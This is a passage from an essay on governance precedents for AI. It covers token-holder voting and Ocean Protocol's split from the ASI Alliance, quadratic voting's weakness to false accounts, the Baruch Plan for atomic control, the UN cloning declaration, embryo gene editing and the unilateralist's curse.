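| No | 455,831 FET (0.18%) | 1,076,131 FET (0.44%) |
| Turnout | 44.81% | 43.79% |
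| Turnout required | 40% | 40% |

These figures imply that about 552 million tokens were eligible. Fetch.ai's network runs on Cosmos software, which normally counts only staked tokens, those that holders have locked up to help secure the network. If a holder doesn't vote, their vote normally passes to the operator who looks after their staked tokens. The 45% turnout may therefore include many holders who never looked at the proposal.

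The turnout requirement gave opponents of the AGIX merger an incentive not to vote. If holders of 21 million of the tokens used to vote yes had stayed away, the proposal would have failed for lack of turnout, whereas if they had voted no, it would have passed by about 220 million to 22 million.

Low turnout also makes it easier for a few large holders to decide the outcome. In the first vote, a majority required about 124 million tokens, or just over 22% of those eligible. If the three largest holders in a network own 15%, 10% and 8% of the tokens, they cannot form a majority together when everyone votes, but at 45% turnout the largest two can pass any proposal. The Fetch.ai totals count only tokens, so they don't show how many people voted.

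Researchers treat decentralisation as a matter of degree. SALT Lab's *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* describes an analysis of more than 100 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which token holders are supposed to govern through software. The lab, at the University of Illinois, used voting results, community discussions and interviews to develop measures of how decentralised and autonomous DAOs are. A network can use a blockchain and still score badly if a few wallets hold most of the votes.

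SingularityNET's rule was "one token one vote", and tokens on both of its blockchains counted equally, according to ASI Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?* Fetch.ai's *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024) reports that majorities of the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities approved the merger, but gives no numbers. It names no other voters, and Ocean Protocol's founder, Bruce Pon, thanked those two communities for the approval, so Ocean's own token holders do not appear to have had a vote.

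AGIX and OCEAN holders could exchange their tokens for FET at a fixed rate of roughly 0.433 FET each, or keep them if they disliked the merger. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, unconverted tokens remained valid, and each project's foundation kept its own governance. The vote therefore approved a common currency but left the three organisations separate.

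In September 2024 the ASI Alliance held another vote, on whether to admit CUDOS, a company that supplies computing power. The Alliance announced that token holders had approved the admission, again without giving a vote count or turnout. The decision added about 89 million FET tokens to the supply, which diluted existing holders' voting power.

### Ocean Protocol leaves

On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the Alliance with immediate effect. It wanted independent funding and control over its own token, and planned to buy back and destroy some of the supply. The Block describes the departure as the foundation's decision and mentions no vote of token holders.

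By then, holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN into FET. This is weaker evidence of broad support for the merger than it seems, because nearly half of all OCEAN had been in one wallet. Ocean had created 719 million tokens, 51% of the supply, for "community incentives" and put them in a wallet that needed the signatures of several keyholders. On 1 July 2025, the keyholders converted 661 million of those tokens into FET. If The Block's 81% includes them, as it should, they account for about 47 percentage points of it, and all other holders' conversions account for only 34.

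The Alliance challenged the conversion in an open letter, *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, asking what vote had authorised it and who had elected the keyholders. According to the letter, Ocean said that the DAO holding the tokens had moved them in June 2025 to Ocean Expeditions, a Cayman Islands company with Pon as its only director. Ocean maintained that the DAO was separate from the foundation. In a post collected by the blockchain analysts Bubblemaps, Ocean added that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions and that the DAO had never signed the merger agreement.

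The wallet's 661 million OCEAN became about 286 million FET, more than all the tokens cast in the first merger vote. If the wallet's tokens had been eligible, a handful of keyholders could have outvoted everyone else.

In November 2025, Fetch.ai and three token holders sued Ocean and its founders in a federal court in New York. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures*, they allege that Ocean misled holders into believing the tokens would remain reserved for community rewards, and that it drove down the price by selling about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the tokens then in circulation. Ocean's lawyer called it a strange lawsuit designed for social media. Goertzel said some of Ocean's actions had surprised him very unpleasantly, but he left the legal questions to the lawyers.

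The founders asked the court in February 2026 to dismiss the case. They argued that the court had no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany or over the decentralised organisation, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. If the court agrees, the lack of an owner and a headquarters will have made it harder to hold anyone to account. The dispute also shows the limits of the Alliance's voting system, since holders who objected had to turn to a state's court.

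### Quadratic voting and false accounts

Quadratic voting is a common proposal for reducing the power of large holders. Casting n votes costs n² tokens, so each extra vote costs more than the one before. One vote costs 1 token, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Someone with 10,000 tokens can cast 100 votes and someone with 100 tokens can cast 10, so having a hundred times the tokens gives a voter only ten times the votes. People can still spend more tokens on the issues they care about most.

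The rule fails if one person can pose as several people, because a holder who divides 10,000 tokens among several accounts gets the cheapest votes in each one.

| Accounts | Tokens in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

In general, T tokens split equally among k accounts buy √(kT) votes. A holder who splits 10,000 tokens among 10,000 false accounts gets 10,000 votes, one for every token. An honest voter with one account would need 100 million tokens to get as many. Quadratic voting without identity checks can therefore be less equal than ordinary token voting.

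False accounts give nobody extra votes in ordinary token voting, because it counts tokens rather than people. 10,000 tokens carry 10,000 votes however many accounts hold them. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that in a very large network no individual could take over enough of it to do harm, and gave Bitcoin as an example. But Bitcoin's security depends on computing power, which costs money, and opening another account gives nobody more influence over the network.

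To count people, a network must establish that each account belongs to a living person with no other account. Government identity documents could do this, but states would then decide who can vote, and people without papers would be left out. A company could scan irises, but voters would have to trust the company and its devices. Acquaintances could vouch for one another, but an organised group could vouch for people who do not exist. All of these methods give whoever runs the check power over the electorate, which is a problem for a network that nobody is supposed to own.

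An imperfect identity check still helps. Suppose each false identity costs 50 tokens on the black market. An attacker with 10,000 tokens would then do best to buy 100 identities and spend the remaining 5,000 tokens on votes. This yields about 707 votes, compared with 10,000 if false identities were free, but it is still seven times what an honest voter with the same number of tokens would get. An attacker could also pay real people to lend their accounts, which no identity check would catch.

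### What defenders can say

Anyone who could afford some FET could vote on the Alliance, whereas the people who use ChatGPT have no vote on what OpenAI builds or whom it merges with. Defenders of token voting can fairly point to this difference, but shareholders in a listed company have much the same right as token holders, and few people would call such a company democratic because of it.

Token holders have money at stake, which gives them a reason to vote carefully on decisions that affect the token's price. But a decision can raise the price and still endanger people who hold no tokens, for example if the network releases a powerful system early to attract investors.

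The public ledger is a better defence. The Alliance could point to the movements of Ocean's tokens because anyone can look them up. Outsiders rarely see a private company's accounts in such detail. The Alliance also invited Ocean to join an independent review that would return decisions about the remaining community tokens to holders. However, the ledger did not prevent the conversion, and the public argument began months later.

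Goertzel's standard is more modest than the slogan of a network without owners. He accepts that a decentralised system will have centres, as long as nobody can lock them in, and he admits that token models rarely work as expected once real people and businesses use them. Ocean's departure partly meets that standard. A founding member left without asking anyone's permission, and the Alliance carried on, as Fetch.ai stressed when it said the partnership had always been voluntary. The foundation could leave because it controlled its own organisation. Holders who had already exchanged their OCEAN for FET could sell the FET, but they had no say over whether Ocean stayed.

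## The Baruch Plan for international ownership of atomic energy

Unlike a blockchain alliance, which can carry on after a member leaves, a pact to give up atomic weapons could hardly survive the loss of a great power, because a country that kept its bombs could threaten those that had destroyed theirs. The UN took up this problem within weeks of its first meeting. On 24 January 1946, less than six months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the General Assembly passed its first resolution, which set up an Atomic Energy Commission. The vote was 47 to none, with four members not voting, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946).

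The Commission's twelve members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council. The Assembly asked it to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. It reported to the Security Council and could only make recommendations.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

The US State Department needed a proposal for the Commission, so it turned to consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, published in March 1946, became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the two officials who oversaw the work.

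The consultants first considered what most people were suggesting, that countries promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check, and unanimously rejected it. Peaceful and military work use the same mines and much the same plants, and a reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, which can go into a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a government intended to do with its material. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such an "immense and dreary task". They also expected inspectors to fall behind the technology, because inspectors could not look for processes they did not know about. Each country's fear that others were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat first.

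The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the dangerous activities. It would run the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. It would also do its own research, including research on weapons, which would attract capable scientists and keep its knowledge up to date. Its exclusive control would make cheating much easier to recognise. An inspector who finds a uranium mine learns very little if countries may mine for peaceful purposes, but if only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is what the consultants' report called a "red light", whatever its owner says it is for.

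The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. National governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a bomb. They were wrong, as Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. The whole plan depended on a distinction between dangerous and safe activities that was less reliable than its designers thought.

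### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left mining and refining to private industry, subject to inspection or licensing by the Authority. He also added punishments, which he thought the consultants had neglected. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for penalties for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous plant without a licence.

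His most controversial change was to allow no Security Council veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. A permanent member could otherwise use its veto to block a penalty against itself. Baruch argued there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

Several prominent Americans thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war. They would not need the Council's permission, and no Council vote could make it safe to punish a great power. For the Soviet government, however, the veto had been a major condition of joining the UN. Baruch had therefore added a clause that had little practical use and that the Soviets were almost certain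 to refuse. Because he had told the American public how important the clause was, he could not easily drop it.

### Who disarms first

The order of steps was a harder problem. Under Baruch's plan, countries would first agree on a charter for the Authority. The Authority would then survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, and take over dangerous plants in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

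Much of this order came from the consultants, who had left the exact timetable to negotiation but insisted that control of raw materials come first. In their chapter on the transition, they also reassured American readers that if the plan broke down partway through, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

The Soviet government worried that the survey would show foreigners where its mines and plants were, and so where to bomb them. It also worried that the United States could then find a reason to stop carrying out the plan, having given up almost nothing. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan would require it to show both at once.

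The American fear of disarming first was just as reasonable. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. If it disarmed first, it could not know whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb of their own. It had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, according to Bertrand Goldschmidt, then scientific adviser to the French delegation, in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986). He thought so small a stock would have been easy to account for, but one side would still have had to act before the other.

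Dividing the process into smaller stages would not have solved the problem. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. A year later the Soviet government added a proposal for international inspection.

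| | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 | Soviet addition, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | National governments | National governments |
| Who checks | The authority's own staff | Mainly each government, with a committee under the Security Council | International inspectors, who visit periodically and investigate suspicions |
| Who punishes | Treaty members, with no veto | National courts, and the Security Council with its veto | The Security Council, with its veto |
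| When the United States gives up its bombs | After controls are working | Within three months | As in Gromyko's plan |

Gromyko objected to majority rule because, of the Commission's twelve members, only Poland reliably sided with the Soviet Union. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that the Soviet people could not count on the "benevolent attitude" of the proposed authority's majority, according to a New Zealand newspaper's report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He would not let such a body interfere in his country's economy. One of his scientific advisers had said more bluntly that any international authority would in reality probably be American.

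### Ten votes to none

In December 1946 Baruch pressed for a vote on a report that contained his main proposals. The Commission met on 30 December at Lake Success, near New York. Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system under the Security Council, that its clause on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled these objections home that evening. Gromyko did accept that inspectors could make their everyday decisions by majority. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto, which would have shown how much the two sides agreed on, but then dropped the idea.

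The report passed by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour, according to the New York Herald Tribune's story by Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, which called the result a triumph for the American plan. (Zaidi and Dafoe's summary places this vote in the Security Council, but it was the Commission's.)

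Excluding abstentions, support was 100%, but the vote only sent a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even with the Council's approval, creating the Authority would have required a treaty, which the Soviet Union was free not to join. Goldschmidt recalls that the Americans never considered going ahead without the Soviet Union. The first Soviet reactor had started up six days before the vote, without the delegates' knowledge.

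The Commission kept working on the plan for more than a year. Its members spent many sessions on whether the Authority should own uranium still in the ground, and decided that it should not. In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the Commission reported an impasse. The General Assembly then approved the majority's plan as the "necessary basis" for effective control, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *International control of atomic energy and the prohibition of atomic weapons* (1949). Like the majority's earlier victory, this approval was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

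The Soviet Union faced no penalty under international law for refusing the plan. Some Americans wanted a harsher response. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would drop atomic bombs on its atomic plants. Truman's government never tried this, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this was partly because the public was tired of war. Voting for the plan did not commit a country to it either. In January 1947, only weeks after voting yes, Britain secretly decided to build its own bomb. The US Congress had cut Britain off from American atomic research the previous summer.

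### Could they have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better-informed negotiators would probably have failed too. A different outcome would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might then have been more accommodating.

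Goldschmidt disagrees and thinks that if every country had adopted a treaty like the later Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1948, it could probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. He bases this on the Soviet proposal of June 1947, which he saw at the time as a new concession. It would have given inspectors access to mines, plants and stockpiles, much as the later treaty did. But he writes that the Western experts had become so convinced that atomic energy was too dangerous to leave in national hands that they no longer seriously considered inspection as an alternative.

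The historian Shane Maddock has argued that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". If so, we can infer little from its rejection about how Stalin would have answered a sincere offer.

Soviet documents give some support to both sides. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international inspection, and Stalin agreed two days later. So the US Energy Department's history on its OSTI science information site goes too far in describing six months in which neither government showed the least inclination to change its position. But Molotov made his request because the Americans were attacking the Soviet plan for its lack of controls. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway warns that the two men's cables do not show that either thought an agreement possible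 or even desirable. He quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

Zaidi and Dafoe make the stronger argument, although they admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Goldschmidt's comparison also leaves out an important difference. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States keep its bombs, while the Soviet offer of 1947 still came with a ban that would have taken them away. The Americans missed an opportunity to test the offer by asking to inspect a few Soviet plants, though Stalin might have refused.

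### The agency and the treaty that came later

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in a speech to the General Assembly in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. It was far weaker than the body Oppenheimer had imagined. It promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and inspects nuclear material, but it does not own the world's mines or reactors. India and other developing countries, with Soviet support, opposed even inspection during the negotiations, according to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, also by Holloway.

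The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the agency's inspections compulsory for most of its members. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being but promised to negotiate in good faith about giving them up. All the other members promised never to build any. These terms were unequal, but they did not require any nuclear power to disarm first.

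Judged by the number of nuclear powers, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections have worked very well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and more than sixty years later there are nine. Nearly every country has joined the treaty. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and let the IAEA verify that it had. Inspection was not the only cause, since alliances and American pressure also kept countries such as West Germany and South Korea from building bombs. Even so, the consultants of 1946 were too pessimistic about what inspection could do while governments kept their own plants.

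The failures are close to what they predicted. India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, acquired nuclear technology, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

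Countries that refuse have fared very differently. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building bombs, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to nuclear trade with India anyway. The Security Council imposed heavy sanctions on North Korea, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. Baruch's worry about the veto therefore had some basis, at least for smaller countries with a powerful ally.

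The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, when both had large arsenals and could exchange similar concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that such parity might also have made a bargain easier in the 1940s.

### What could inspectors of AI look for?

Trained AI models are harder to track than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a country that hands over a kilogram no longer has it, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours and keep the original. Chips and large data centres are easier to find and count, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. The consultants' "red light" could also work for AI. If only an international body were allowed to carry out training runs above a certain size, any other run of that size would be a violation,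 and inspectors would not need to guess its purpose.

But uranium had few other uses in 1946, whereas banks, hospitals and film studios also use the chips that train advanced models. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed limit on the size of training runs would allow increasingly capable systems. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary businesses.

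An AI agency would also need to know as much as the companies it inspected. The consultants thought only a body that did its own research could know that much, while Glenn's proposed UN agency would mainly certify other people's work. Inspectors who learned enough to judge an advanced model might also know enough to help a rival build one. The Soviet government had a similar fear in 1946 about maps of its mines.

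*Cold War to Code War*, an article by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity, and treats the sacrifice in arms control as largely symbolic. But the Soviet Union's fear of revealing its bombing targets was about a concrete risk, as is a company's fear of losing its model weights. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) makes the more practical suggestion that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The IAEA's record supports this, provided that a few failures are tolerable, which they might not be with a technology that one country could use to overpower all the others.

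Another large difference between atomic energy in 1946 and AI today is who owns the technology. The US government owned the bombs, the factories and most of the secrets, so it could offer to hand them over. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and a government that wanted to give them to an international authority would first have to buy them, seize them or pass a law. Models with open weights have no single owner who could surrender every copy.

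With AI, countries would argue over who stops development first rather than who disarms first. The leading developer would have to give up its advantage in return for a promise, and those behind would have to let foreigners inspect their work before catching up. Nuclear powers eventually found limits easier to accept because a country that can survive an attack and strike back gains little from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

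## The UN declaration on human cloning and the gene-edited babies

Few people have ever wanted a cloned child, so human cloning should have been far easier to ban than the atomic bomb. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning laws, found that every country in the UN talks favoured a ban. Yet after four years the General Assembly passed only a non-binding declaration, on a divided vote.

To clone a mammal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, came from such an egg. In reproductive cloning, scientists place the resulting embryo in a womb. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, they destroy the embryo by taking its stem cells, which they hope to use to grow tissue for transplants. People who believe that human life begins at fertilisation think research cloning also creates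 a human being (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*), and that belief divided the UN.

### From a treaty to a declaration

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning only. Both countries had already banned research cloning at home, but they left it for later because they knew other countries would disagree about it, according to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, an account by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. The United States, Spain and the Vatican wanted to ban both kinds of cloning because they feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly approve research cloning. Britain, China, Singapore and Sweden would not accept a ban on research cloning.

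By the autumn of 2002 about 40 countries supported a total ban, enough to prevent a consensus on the narrower treaty. Early in 2003 Germany's parliament told the country's diplomats to change their position. That autumn 45 countries, including the United States, sponsored a resolution for a total ban, while 14, including Britain, China and Japan, sponsored one that would have let each country decide about research cloning.

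Supporters of the total ban thought they had a majority, but the legal committee, in which all member states sit, never voted on either text. On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to adjourn the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The Assembly later cut the delay to one year. When talks resumed in 2004, the committee gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration.

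The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The countries in favour were 71% of those voting for or against but only 44% of the members, because 37 abstained and another 36 were absent. The Russian and Libyan delegates told the Assembly that they had voted in favour, although the official record lists both countries as absent.

The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible ...". A government could read this as a ban on all human cloning or only on the forms it already considered contrary to human dignity. Uganda voted yes because it opposed the destruction of embryos. South Africa, which abstained, called the wording deliberately ambiguous and thought it left room for research cloning.

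### What the countries that voted no did next

Immediately after the vote, several delegates said the declaration would change nothing. Britain called it a "weak, non-binding political statement", and India, South Korea and the Netherlands also noted that it was not binding. Singapore's delegate complained that other states had "hijacked" the original plan. The explanations recorded by the United Nations also show that a country's vote did not reliably indicate its own laws.

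| Country | Vote | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Ban | Allowed under strict control |
| China | No | Opposed | Allowed under strict control |
| India | No | Opposed | Decided case by case |
| Norway | No | Ban | Ban |
| South Africa | Abstained | Opposed | Allowed under strict control |
| United States | Yes | No national ban | No national ban |

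Norway banned both kinds of cloning but voted no because the text lacked consensus. The United States had campaigned internationally for a total ban but had not passed one itself. The New Atlantis, an American journal, complained that the country put no limits on privately funded embryo research.

Research cloning continued after the vote. In May 2005, two months later, scientists in Newcastle announced that they had cloned a human embryo under a British licence. The same month, a South Korean team claimed to have made stem cells from cloned embryos, but it had fabricated its results. Scientists in Oregon finally made such cells in 2013, although the United States had led the campaign for a total ban.

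UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reopened the question in 2008. Its expert working group recommended a treaty that year, decided in 2009 that one would be premature, and recommended one again in 2010. Germany, which had proposed a treaty in 2001, now argued against one. In 2011 some members of UNESCO's expert committee on bioethics wanted to vote on the working group's final statement, but the chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus. The experts called for a binding ban again in 2015, and this time the government representatives welcomed their report. Langlois, however, found no sign that anyone had begun drafting a treaty.

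### Did people choose to stop cloning?

Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that AGI is not inevitable, writing that "we can slow or stop development if we choose to do so". So far nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. A company linked to a religious sect announced one in December 2002 but never proved it existed. It is harder to tell how much the apparent absence of cloned babies is due to a collective choice.

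The UN's declaration deserves little of the credit. Many countries had already banned reproductive cloning when it passed, and it required nothing of the rest. The Council of Europe has a binding protocol against cloning, but by 2017 only 23 of its 47 members had ratified it. A treaty might have helped developing countries that had no laws on cloning, several of which told UNESCO they wanted a treaty.

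National laws matter more than the UN declaration, because a doctor who ignores them can go to prison. But the United States had no national ban, although its drug regulator claimed authority over any attempt. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby there either. Scientists' own judgement probably did more than the law to prevent it. Most people on both sides of the ethical debate agreed that it would be wrong to try while cloning was so dangerous for mother and child. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs.

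Demand for reproductive cloning was also weak. Infertile couples can usually have a child by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), if necessary with donated eggs or sperm, and few of them want a copy of someone. Cloning businesses have appeared where customers exist, such as companies that clone pet dogs for about $50,000. Research cloning had more supporters, and governments could not agree to stop it. Scientists lost much of their interest in research cloning after 2007, when they learned to make similar stem cells from ordinary skin cells.

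Cloning therefore supports Lazar and Pascal's claim that a technology is not inevitable, but it is a weak precedent for AGI because human cloning was dangerous and few people wanted it. Lazar and Pascal themselves warn that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into an AI company, that investment will determine its agenda, and nobody had invested anything close to that amount in human cloning.

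### He Jiankui's experiment

Editing an embryo's genes is technically easier than cloning a person. The editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. A change made in an embryo can reach every cell of the child's body, including eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit it. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions had been answered and society broadly agreed to it.

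In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of human embryos. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls had already been born, and a third child followed. The experiment had little medical justification, because fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV. Hunt (2026) recalls in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that other scientists condemned the experiment, partly because nobody knew how the edits might affect the girls' health.

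The General Assembly's 2005 declaration arguably covered gene-edited babies too, since it calls on states to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity. China voted against the declaration, but its own guidelines had forbidden the procedure since 2003. The guidelines carried no criminal penalties, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Since 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime in China.

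The punishment came from a national court. It may have deterred other scientists, but it could not undo the edits, just as a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

### Embryo editing in 2025 and 2026

Seventy countries now prohibit heritable gene editing, according to Hunt. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. A month later, about 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents met in Berkeley, California, to discuss new reproductive technologies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that some attendees wanted to prevent disease, and some also hoped for smarter and stronger children.

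Three American start-ups, Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, were considering embryo editing by the end of that year. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics, which was testing its method on cells in New York by September, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

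These companies have a better business case than a cloning clinic would have had. Existing gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, but a founder of Preventive has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, but testing is not enough for a small group.

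The technology has also improved. Two teams reported in 2026 that they had edited human embryos with base editing, a form of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. It caused less damage to chromosomes than the older method, but some embryos still carried the edit in only some of their cells, and both teams found changes in genes they had not meant to edit. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that the ban should stay for now because no one can test a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child.

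American law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But Undark describes a concern that companies might try to overturn the restriction or offer the procedure in a country with looser laws.

### The unilateralist's curse

A ban that nearly everyone supports can fail because one person disagrees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one tends to take it, even if most of the others judge it wrong. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not.

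The curse can arise even when everyone wants what is best for the world, as they do in the model in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Each actor estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is actually harmful, each actor has some chance p of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that all n actors hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

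Suppose 20 laboratories could each edit an embryo, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%.

| Actors | If each has a 1% chance of wrongly acting | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

He Jiankui may have been partly after fame, so he does not fit the model perfectly, but the arithmetic is the same for selfish mistakes. It also explains why a strong professional consensus offered limited protection. If 500 laboratories had the skill and each had a 1 in 200 chance of trying, the probability that at least one would try would be 92%.

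One remedy is for everyone who could act to hold a majority vote and accept the result. With 20 voters who each have a 5% chance of error, at least 11 would have to make the same mistake, which has about a one in two billion chance of happening. Countries that lost the cloning vote did not accept the result and said at once that they would carry on. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether a country that intends to ignore the result should have a vote. They also see an argument for including everyone the decision would affect, as well as those able to act. A vote limited to people with the skill could be skewed, because some who thought the technology harmful would never have learned the skill.

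Another remedy is to obey existing laws. This works within a country, but between countries it recreates the problem, because the government that views a step most favourably sets the limit for everyone. A start-up looking for a permissive country would be relying on this. Actors who cannot consult one another can still be more cautious, and the more of them there are, the more beneficial a step should seem before any one of them takes it.

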